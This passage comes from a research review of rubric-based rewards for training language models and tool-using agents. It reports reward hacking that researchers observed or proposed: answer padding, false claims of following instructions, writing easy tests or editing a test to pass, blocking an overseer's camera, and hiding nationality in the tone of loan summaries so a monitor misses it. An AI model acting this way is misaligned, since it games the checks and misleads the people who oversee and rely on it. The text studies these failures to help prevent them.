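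The benchmarks also use rubrics, and the main results compare the methods with each other, not with the untrained model. These results therefore can't show whether GEAR prevents the kind of fall seen in the medical experiment with Qwen3-4B. Lv and colleagues also point out that GEAR can't restore an item the rubric leaves out.

### Missing items or the sum?

Another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the missing-items explanation. The researchers added one item to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With an ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The added item and grouping bring gains of 8.2 and 10.8 points separately and 17.1 together, so they seem to address mostly different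 problems.

The added item had an unfair advantage because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria in the test. The training judge also applied the item poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed it and judged about half of the failures unjustified.

Results in other subjects also count against blaming the sum alone. The researchers trained separate policies on science, dialogue and writing tasks with the same kind of weighted sum. Two judges then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. In the last column, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as whether the answer avoids repetition and unhelpful material:

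| Subject | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

The percentages exclude ties and pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. Both judges overwhelmingly preferred the policy trained on the weighted sum in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. The writing result suggests that summing does not always do serious harm. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work extra material into the text instead of tacking it on, but they leave the question open.

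In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained policy's answers overall, yet it passed hardly any of them on the criterion against padding. It apparently gave their greater completeness more weight than their length, while GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Grouping the original science items recovered only about 3 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups, so the wording mattered more in science than in medicine.

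Even in medicine, ProRubric's 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. Some of the untrained model's advantage comes from short, cautious answers that fail most of the specific requirements. But ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. When the researchers took 35 medical answers and added relevant material that no rubric item required, the reward still rose by 49 points under ProRubric and 41 under the weighted sum. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of the pairs it decided.

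Both explanations probably hold. Missing rubric items would explain why padding loses so few points, and adding up the item scores helps explain why it gains so many. A developer who fixes only one of these problems should expect a policy to keep exploiting the other.

### The price of strict rules

A conjunction gives the policy fewer partial rewards to learn from. Suppose a policy meets each of ten items 70% of the time, independently. It meets all ten in 2.8% of attempts, so about 80% of GRPO groups of eight attempts contain no success and provide no training signal.

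The medical experiments with ProRubric show this drawback. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group of items, about two-thirds of the sampled GRPO groups received identical rewards. Appropriateness, at 36.9, was as good as with several groups of items, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports a similar problem with a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer, which left most GRPO groups without a useful signal. Training with summed rubric items improved steadily and gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

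A strict rule can still work better when partial success has little value. In a test by He and colleagues, the model scored 58.1 when trained with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 when rewarded for the share of items met. But their benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every item, which is the same rule the all-or-nothing reward uses. Rewarding the share of items met did better in one of the three categories, where instructions carry over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4). The paper reports a score of 55.7 for a mix of both rewards, although the mix's three category scores average only 52.8.

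Strict groups also discourage long lists, even when the user needs one. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9, because ProRubric's policy sometimes left out niche methods.

### Sums over steps

High rewards for some steps of an attempt can make up for low rewards on others, just as they can across the items of a rubric. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward model that scored each step of a written solution. In one example, a solution opened with three steps of planning and then made mistakes in the calculation. Adding up the rewards for later steps made the planning more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem.

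Cheng and colleagues avoided this by giving each solution the score of its worst step, so good planning couldn't make up for a wrong calculation. Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed almost immediately, while training on the worst step's score reached results comparable to training on correct final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

When an agent's reward is summed over a whole task, the agent can earn more by working longer. *T1* (2026) trains an agent that works in a computer terminal and uses the number of tests passed as the reward. The researchers warn that this can encourage the agent to prolong its attempts just to pass more tests, so they monitored the number of turns. Their main run, with a 122-billion-parameter model, still used the count without adjusting for length.

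## Training agents on step-by-step rubric scores

Most of the training experiments above graded a finished written answer. An agent takes many actions before it finishes, so it can raise its score by using one step to make a later step easier to pass, or by repeating an action that has already earned points. Agents also leave evidence such as changed files and rejected commands, so some rubric items can be checked without relying on a judge's reading of a text.

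### Training on approval alone

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, while multi-step hacking requires several steps that wouldn't earn the reward separately. Multi-step hacking can be much harder to detect, because an early step can undermine how later steps are evaluated.

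Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step of an attempt to raise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for that step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the same step to raise only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead but the training doesn't, so the agent has no incentive to learn a long plan unless the overseer can see the point of each step.

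The billing example shows what this gains and what it costs. Add a Step D, in which the agent names the failing test and changes its expected total to match the faulty output, but doesn't run anything. On the same five items, it earns two points for naming the test and one for changing no unrelated file, or 3/10. Suppose the agent also gets a final reward of 1 if the test passes, and that the test eventually passes 40% of the time after Step A, 60% after Step B and always after Step D. Without discounting, the totals are:

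| Step | Rubric score | Average later reward | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: states a vague hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| B: finds the decisive evidence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| D: rewrites the test | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours Step D because the final reward is the same whether the agent fixes the bug or rewrites the test. MONA ranks Step D last, but it favours Step A over Step B because the rubric scores Step A too highly and no later result can correct that score.

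The quality of the step judge is therefore decisive. In Kim and colleagues' web browsing tests, guidance from an untrained judge sometimes left an agent completing fewer tasks than it did alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now. They suggest that an agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. The rubric item "states a hypothesis" rewards that kind of explanation.

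### Rules that agents met to the letter

MONA's experiments include two measured cases of literal satisfaction by agents, both in environments the researchers built to make hacking possible. Both cases used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent, on tasks with only two steps.

In the programming task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The agent earned a second reward based on how many of these tests its code passed. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were too easy, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the agent earned less reward, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

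The judge's standard left out coverage, a rubric gap that MONA didn't fill. MONA helped because the agent got no extra reward for easy tests when it wrote them. If easy tests are also more likely to be correct, even an agent trained with MONA has a slight reason to prefer them, though this didn't spoil the result here. The researchers had also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it tried during training.

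In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality. The agent trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality.

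The agent trained in the ordinary way had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Across the test applications, swapping nationalities sharply reduced this agent's accuracy but did not affect the accuracy of the agent trained with MONA.

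The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the agent to hide nationality in the tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning it. The experiment still shows that an agent can satisfy a rule about wording while defeating its purpose.

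A third experiment used a simple grid game with longer attempts. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. It can instead block the camera with one box and then score with both. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while agents trained one step at a time did not. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, agents trained to look some intermediate distance ahead still performed well without blocking the camera.

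MONA only offers protection if the approval for a step doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by having a frozen model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, then scoring the result. The agent again learned to signal nationality, this time to the frozen model. Many automatic methods for scoring steps also use later results, so they don't offer MONA's protection.

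MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that checks for each expected test and returns a memorised answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. They also expect MONA to reduce performance, since an agent trained with it can't easily learn a brilliant move that no overseer understands. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

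### Checklists for agents that use tools

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents that converse with users and call tools. They divided each conversation into turns, each of which begins with a user's message, may include several tool calls, and ends with the agent's reply. They used GPT-5 to write a checklist for every turn from recorded conversations, which cost about ten cents per conversation.

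Each item contains a question, a reference to the part of the recorded conversation it came from, conditions for passing, examples of failure and a weight. It also specifies whether to check the reasoning, a tool call or the reply, and may list other items as prerequisites. Some items are strict, so the conversation ends if the agent hasn't met them by the end of the turn, because the next user message comes from the recording and might not make sense otherwise.

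In one conversation, the payment for a van comes out above the user's $500 target. A rubric item with a weight of 0.2 requires the agent to offer at least one way to lower the cost and not to go on to write a caption. This item combines two requirements, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges of written answers often gave credit when an answer met only half of such an item.

The judge reads the conversation after every step and marks which items the agent has met so far. A step earns an item's weight if

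- the item was unmet before the step and met after it, and
- all the item's prerequisites were already met before the step.

A turn's score is the total weight earned, which can't exceed 1, and the conversation's score is the average over its turns. An agent that makes the same useful tool call five times earns no more than one that makes it once. Taken literally, the second condition gives no credit for an item met in the same step as its prerequisite, which could discourage an agent from doing two pieces of work in one action.

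The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter base model to imitate 8,000 recorded conversations. They then trained it with checklist scores on 7,500 more, with another 500 held out for validation. This took 680 hours on 64 graphics processors. The conversations had no real tools behind them, so a language model generated the result of any tool call that wasn't in the recording. The same model also served as the judge. It is fairly small, using 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

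The trained agent then took three public benchmarks of tool use that don't use these checklists:

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first imitation stage | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| After imitating the second set too | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| After checklist training instead | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The judge model itself | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

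Checklist training beat imitation on all three benchmarks, and the trained agent outscored its own judge on two of them. It scored below the judge on τ²-Bench, where conversations can be much longer than those used in training. In a separate experiment that started from a stronger 8-billion-parameter model and used training data made for τ²-Bench, checklist training scored 41.4 and imitation scored 32.8.

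These are good results on tests outside the rubric, which much of the evidence on written answers lacks. But the comparison is between checklist training and imitation, so it doesn't show whether training would have worked as well if the same judge had given each conversation one overall score.

### Faster learning, then collapse

Zhang, Song and colleagues tried three ways to assign credit from the checklists. Trajectory-level training gives every step in a conversation the same advantage, based on the average score over all turns. Turn-level training compares attempts one turn at a time. Step-level training compares attempts on each checklist item and credits the steps that led to meeting it.

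The agent trained at the step level learned fastest, followed by the one trained at the turn level. But as training continued, agents given finer-grained credit collapsed earlier and more severely, while the agent trained at the trajectory level was more stable and kept improving. The researchers therefore used detailed checklists but gave credit for the conversation as a whole.

They blame noise from the judge and the simulated tools. GRPO can amplify a small mistake when nearly all attempts get the same result. Suppose 48 attempts all meet an item, but the judge wrongly marks one of them as failing. The average mark is 0.979 and the standard deviation is 0.143, so the advantage for the unlucky attempt on that item is

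(0 − 0.979) / 0.143 ≈ −6.9

If a grader wrongly fails a good action on the only open item at a step, training strongly discourages that action. In trajectory-level training, the same mistake on one of ten equally weighted items lowers the score for a single-turn conversation by 0.1. If scores in the group have a standard deviation of 0.15, the advantage falls by only about 0.7.

The explanation is plausible. Trajectory-level training earned higher rewards with larger groups of attempts, which give less noisy comparisons. A more direct test would repeat the step-level run with a more accurate judge. Zhang, Song and colleagues suggest a better judge might make step-level credit workable, but they leave this for later.

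The collapse looks more like unstable training than ordinary reward hacking. The researchers measured it by the checklist reward on validation conversations, and an agent that had learned to fool the judge should have kept scoring well on that measure. However, step-level training doesn't optimise exactly the same quantity. When an agent meets a checklist item, every earlier step at which the item was available also gets credit, including steps that contributed nothing. An agent could therefore learn to make useless tool calls even if the judge made no errors.

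The evidence doesn't rule this out. The benchmark results come only from the agent with trajectory-level credit, so they don't show what the agents with finer credit were doing before or during their collapse.

### Paying once for each item

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the noise of a language model judge by scoring steps during training with a rubric of fixed rules about what changed in the environment. Each rule returns 1 or 0 based on the situation before an action, the action and the feedback after it.

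The rules come in three categories. Evidence rules reward finding something relevant, such as the location of an apple the agent has to fetch. Execution rules reward doing something the task requires, such as picking up the apple. Invalidity rules penalise commands that the environment rejects and repeated actions that have no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote five rules per category for each of three environments before training began. Ordinary code fills in the details for each task.

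The motivation for scoring each step is that early attempts nearly always fail. In samples from early in the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% of attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would compare contained no success. The researchers report that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts still provided a useful signal. That figure is generous because it includes every action the environment could execute, even those that made no progress, and the training rules give no credit for execution alone.

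The simplest reward adds up the rules that each step satisfies. This leaves a loophole, because an agent can satisfy the same rule again and again. TRCA therefore adds a second reward that pays for an evidence or execution rule only the first time the agent satisfies it:

payment for a rule = weight × (1 if satisfied now) × (1 if never satisfied before)

However long the attempt lasts, these payments can't add up to more than the total weight of the rules. In an invented example with ten such rules worth 0.2 each, one agent finds the apple and then looks at it nine more times, while another satisfies a different rule at each of ten steps:

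| Reward | Looks at the apple ten times | Satisfies ten different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pays every time | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pays once per rule | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| TRCA's mixture | 0.56 | 2.00 |

The mixture gives 80% of the weight to the reward given once and 20% to the one given every time, so repeating an old success still gets a fifth of the reward for a new one. TRCA reduces the incentive to repeat old successes but doesn't remove it, though the penalty for useless repetition, which the table leaves out, should reduce it further. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report seeing an agent exploit repeated rewards. Their stated concern is that these rewards make the most important steps stand out less.

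Even if the reward gives credit for each step only once, an agent that puts the apple in the right place and then takes it out keeps the credit, because the reward never deducts anything for undoing progress.

The agents trained on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and on shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In both, the environment itself decides whether the agent succeeded. The figures are averages over three runs:

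| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on final results only | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

GraphGPO gives steps credit according to how they relate to successful attempts. TRCA's lead over it on ALFWorld is too small to mean much, since TRCA's results with the small model varied by 2.7 points between runs. The lead on WebShop is clearer, and both methods comfortably beat training on final results alone. TRCA also learned faster than GRPO on tasks that require moving two objects, reaching 69% success after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO had reached 47% after 6,400.

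Removing either reward hurt performance in all three environments, and removing the one given only once hurt more. This fits the idea that new progress should get most of the credit. On ALFWorld, agents rewarded only for new progress scored 88.3%, against 92.0% with both rewards. But removing the other reward also removed every penalty for invalid actions, so the lower score doesn't show that rewarding repetition is useful.

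TRCA's results also indirectly support the explanation that noise caused CM2's collapse. TRCA assigns credit to individual steps using deterministic rules, and its success rates on training and validation tasks rose together without diverging markedly. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm the explanation.

### What an environment can check

An environment can confirm that an object moved, a file changed or a command failed, regardless of what the agent writes about it, which a judge that only reads text can't do. TRCA also leaves the agent's written reasoning out of the training update, so the agent can't earn credit directly by describing its work well.

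Many rubric items don't translate into such rules. For the five items in the billing example, a program could check roughly this much:

| Item | What a program could check |
|---|---|
| Names the failing test | Whether the test's name appears in the text |
| States a hypothesis | Almost nothing |
| Runs a command relevant to the failure | Whether the command uses files connected to the test |
| Changes no unrelated file | The list of changed files |
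| Obtains evidence that separates the hypothesis from its rival | Whether the output contains the stored price, if the designer knows this is decisive |

The last item is the most valuable and the hardest to automate, because a designer would have to work out most of the diagnosis before writing the rule. Fixed rules are easier to write for ALFWorld, where the agent picks from a list of permitted actions and the instruction names the object and its destination.

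An environment can also confirm that an agent took an action without confirming that the action served its purpose. When agents answer questions by searching, TRCA's rules can credit them for opening a relevant passage, even if they use nothing in it, or for submitting an answer in the right format, even if it is wrong. The answer's correctness affects only the final reward. A language-model judge could look for a connection between the passage and the agent's next decision, although it might be fooled.

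CM2's checklists cover things that state changes wouldn't reveal, such as whether a reply offers a sensible alternative. But its simulated tools can't provide independent facts. If the agent makes a call that a real service would reject, the simulator may return a made-up but plausible result, and the judge may accept it. An agent could conceivably learn to exploit this, though the gains on outside benchmarks suggest that CM2's agent mainly learned other things.

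### Tying step scores to the result

ARCO, the method of Tian and colleagues, uses a language model to score steps but corrects it with the final result. A small rubric model reads the attempt so far and the latest action, writes three criteria for that action and scores each from −1 to 1. The average is the step's score. As the agent trains, the rubric model also trains, to reduce

(sum of the step scores − final result)²

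where the final result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An agent that adds impressive but useless steps may earn more at first, but the rubric model then learns that the extra points didn't lead to correct answers. A lucky guess still counts as a success in this formula. The rubric model should learn to give guesses low scores only because most of them fail.

ARCO's approach is close to the opposite of MONA, which keeps results out of the approval. It makes sense when the final check is hard to cheat, as it was here, because the agent's answer had to match the correct one exactly. If the final check were a test that the agent could rewrite, the rubric model would learn to reward rewriting it.

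Tian and colleagues compared ARCO with training on the final result alone and with rubrics that a fixed judge applied to the whole attempt. The latter included the method of Gunjal and colleagues. The table shows the share of 500 questions answered correctly, using the best of the methods in each group:

| Questions and agent | Final result only | Rubric with a fixed judge | ARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
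| HotpotQA, Qwen | 41.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 35.0% | 30.2% | 36.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen | 63.4% | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama | 58.2% | 53.8% | 59.6% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MuSiQue, Llama | 18.8% | 16.0% | 21.6% |

In five of the six settings, ordinary training on the final result beat training on any rubric with a fixed judge. When a program can check the answer, a rubric for the whole attempt may add more error than information. ARCO came first in all six settings, but it led the best alternative by only 4 to 14 questions.

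The Qwen agent did better on HotpotQA when the rubric model wrote new criteria for each step than when it used three fixed criteria (38.0%) or gave scores without writing any criteria (39.8%). Writing more criteria didn't help. With nine per step, the rubric model mostly paraphrased about three ideas. A rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion.

The criteria may not fully explain the scores. Tian and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, and asked it which action the rubric was written for. It chose correctly 42% to 55% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance, but the rubric often fitted another step about as well. Training also uses the final result to correct only the sum of the step scores, so an individual score may not match the criterion written beside it.

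### Cancelling the reward

Some actions are bad enough that no amount of good work should make up for them. In SynthAgent, which Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, built to train small agents, each task comes with a list of forbidden actions. An agent repairing a database might not be allowed to reboot the system, for example. The reward is

reward = F × (G + Q) / 2

where F is 0 if the agent did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise, G is the share of subgoals it completed, and Q is the share of required exchanges with the user. The exchanges matter because the instructions deliberately leave out details that the agent has to ask for.

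The rule about forbidden actions prevents one kind of compensation, but asking questions can still make up for missed subgoals. An agent that asks every required question and completes no subgoals earns 0.5, the same as an agent that completes every subgoal without asking anything. An agent trained on this score could therefore learn to ask questions routinely, whether or not it uses the answers. The formula allows this behavior, but the researchers do not report seeing it.

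Cancelling the reward also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If a task has three forbidden actions and the judge wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, independently, then about 14% of attempts with no forbidden action get no reward. A rule that detects the action in the environment would be safer, but SynthAgent uses a language model both to judge attempts and to simulate the tools.

Lyu and colleagues take the subgoals from stronger models' attempts at each task, and discard the task if those attempts skipped too many planned steps. This should produce fewer impossible items than writing a checklist from the request alone. Kim and colleagues found such items in checklists for web agents. Using several attempts should also make the subgoals less dependent on one route than CM2's checklists, which come from a single recording. Lyu and colleagues report that their trained models, with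 8 to 14 billion parameters, beat a 32-billion-parameter model on several agent benchmarks. That result supports the method as a whole, including its 15,096 invented tasks, but doesn't isolate the effect of the reward rule.

### Padding, token checks and narration

The researchers measured MONA's easy tests and coded loan summaries using checks that weren't part of the reward. Critics of rubrics also expect agents to pad attempts with unnecessary tool calls, run checks and ignore the results, and describe their work item by item to get a higher score from the judge. These remain conjectures for the training methods above, and some are more likely under one method than another.

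Any reward that counts the same success repeatedly would encourage padding. CM2's trajectory score doesn't count repeats, TRCA's counts them at a reduced rate, and ARCO's training discourages padding. But a benchmark that only counts successes gives full marks to an agent that makes ten unnecessary calls before reaching the right result, so higher success rates don't rule out that an agent has learned to pad.

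The best indirect evidence is for narration. He et al. saw a model gain unearned credit by claiming in its written answers that it had followed all the instructions. An agent could do the same wherever a judge reads its reasoning or replies, as CM2's judge does. It couldn't do so directly under TRCA, whose rules depend only on actions and their effects.

Checks that an agent runs only for show would be harder to catch. An item such as "runs the tests before finishing" is easy to verify because the environment can confirm that the tests ran, but that doesn't show whether a failure would have changed what the agent did next. A researcher could test this with a change like the swap of nationalities in the loan task, by planting a fault that the agent's check should reveal and seeing whether the agent tries to fix it or finishes anyway.

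## Changing the rubric during training, and other repairs

Developers who notice a policy meeting the wording of rubric items but not their purpose can add an item that penalizes this, group items so that easy ones earn nothing alone, or stop training early. None of these fixes updates the rubric as the policy learns, so the policy can keep finding easy ways to earn points until training stops. Newer repairs change the rubric during training or change how the judge applies it.

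A repair has worked if judges that weren't used in it keep rating the policy's output higher as training continues. If their ratings still peak and then fall, the repair has only delayed or slowed the problem. Most of the evidence again comes from studies of written answers, but one study trained a research agent.

### New items from the policy's own answers

People who write a rubric before training have to guess how the policy will go wrong. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) added new items during training, based on the policy's answers. At each training step, they sampled eight answers to a question from the current policy and eight from a control model, which was either the untrained model or the previous step's policy. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the answers in pairs, listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned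 them into weighted items. After removing duplicates, the system added about eight new items to the human-written ones.

One rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about calcium carbonate gets the same full score as one that leaves it out, but comparing the two makes the padding visible.

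Many of the new items asked for evidence, practical steps or a clear treatment of uncertainty. Others targeted padding; one required that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The researchers had told o3-mini to look for signs that an answer was gaming the rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday requests and measured how often its answers beat those of a reference model:

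| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Plain score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Same, plus fixed general items | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Same, plus new items (control: untrained model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Same, plus new items (control: previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

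With the previous step as the control, the new items raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after correction for length. The fixed general items, which Rezaei and colleagues took from the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues, did almost as well on the corrected measure. The new items had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard.

The choice of control affects which faults the method can find. If a habit spreads slowly, answers from neighbouring training steps both have it, so comparing them won't reveal it, but a comparison with the untrained model would. Using the untrained model as the control also gives better length-corrected scores, though only by about one point.

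Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding items. They treat true quality as a weighted sum of items, some of which the rubric lacks, and show that

error in the training update ≤ S × (total weight of the missing items)

where S measures how sensitive the policy's answer probabilities are to its parameters. Each missing item that the method finds lowers this limit, but the error itself can still grow. Suppose a rubric lacks both an item for covering more points and an item for being brief. The two would pull the policy in opposite directions, so leaving out both does little harm, while adding only the first makes answers longer. The argument also assumes that the judge marks every item correctly.

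### An evolving rubric for a research agent

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to an agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and writes reports with citations. The judge scores only the final report, but GPT-4.1, which writes the new rubric items, also receives each attempt's search results.

For each question, a language model searches the web and then writes permanent rubric items. During training, GPT-4.1 compares several attempts at the same question and adds more items. Positive items reward useful findings that the rubric lacks, and negative items penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word from sources, which makes citations look more accurate.

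To keep the list short, the system deletes added items on which every attempt scores the same, then keeps those whose scores vary most. This favours items that separate the attempts over items that matter more. Among eight attempts, an item that splits them evenly has a standard deviation of 0.50, while an item that only one attempt fails has 0.33. An item about style could therefore displace one about a rare but serious fault. If every attempt copies from its sources, the item against copying is deleted, although under GRPO keeping it wouldn't help at that step.

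Without the evolving items, the agent's average on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened over 2,500 training steps. This could be because fixed rubrics become less useful as training continues, or because the new items mainly added knowledge from the searches, which is one of their purposes. The benchmark averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Hiding part of the rubric

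Training reinforces a trick most strongly when the trick earns reward every time. Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, whose medical and science policies declined under ordinary rubric training, tried to make such tricks unreliable. Their method, Rubric Dropout, omits a random share of each rubric's items at every training step. It always keeps at least three items and uses the same ones for all answers to a question, so the answers remain comparable.

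In the billing example, the full rubric always scores Step A, which states a vague hypothesis, above Step B, which finds the decisive evidence. Dropout that leaves out two of the five items gives ten possible rubrics, of which five score Step A higher and five score Step B higher. The margin doesn't affect the size of the update in a GRPO group of two, so the updates cancel out on average. Dropout therefore removes the push towards Step A but doesn't create one towards Step B. It doesn't help with Step C, which rewrites the test, because the full rubric has no rule against doing that.

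For larger groups, Yang and colleagues calculate how much noise dropout adds to an answer's lead over the group average:

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ(w × d)²

Here f is the share of items left out, w is an item's weight and d is how far the answer's mark on that item is from the group's average. An answer that beats the average by three points on one item gets three times the variance of one that beats it by one point on each of three items. Noise slows learning, so tricks that depend on a single item should spread more slowly. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

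The table compares dropout with their ordinary runs, using the same 8-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude as the outside check. An over-claimed item is one that GPT-4o-mini accepts and Claude rejects. The figures are averages over training steps 400 to 600:

| Subject | Items left out | Claude's score | Gap between the judges | Over-claimed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
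| Medicine | None | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 points | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 56.8% | 29.9 points | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4% | 29.5 points | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the items left out. Its peak was only slightly higher with dropout. When the researchers extended training to two passes through the data, the policies with dropout stayed ahead. In medicine, though, GPT-4o-mini still over-claimed more than a third of the items.

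The smaller gains may be chance, since nearly every result comes from one training run. With half the rubric items left out, a 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points in medicine in its first run, but a second run scored 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Rubrics also contain near-copies of the same requirement. If training drops each of two copies independently half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time, so Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar items together. This raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. The largest gain depends on which of two runs they compared, and the other comparison shows a loss of 1.1 points.

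Dropout hides some rubric items at each step, but it doesn't fix the bad ones that remain. One of their training rubrics is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Its 16 items call for a brief answer about ages, but also for a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy that satisfies them all will write a poor answer to a simple question.

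Yang and colleagues also tested a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to the items that best separate the answers. Claude's score averaged 27.0% in medicine, below the 28.2% for the ordinary rubric, and over-claiming rose to 42.2%. One possible reason is that the items with the most varied marks include some that the policy is beginning to exploit. The DR Tulu agent's method could have the same problem because it keeps the items with the most varied scores, although it also continually adds new ones.

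### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before a policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Rubric Dropout's) uses one model to attack each rubric and another to repair it. The attacker tries to write an answer that passes every item but fails the task. One judge checks that the answer passes, and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.

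The repair model then rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the change if the bad answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer agrees that the new rubric keeps the valid parts of the old one. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, the original rubric gives full marks to an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the repaired rubric also checks the continent.

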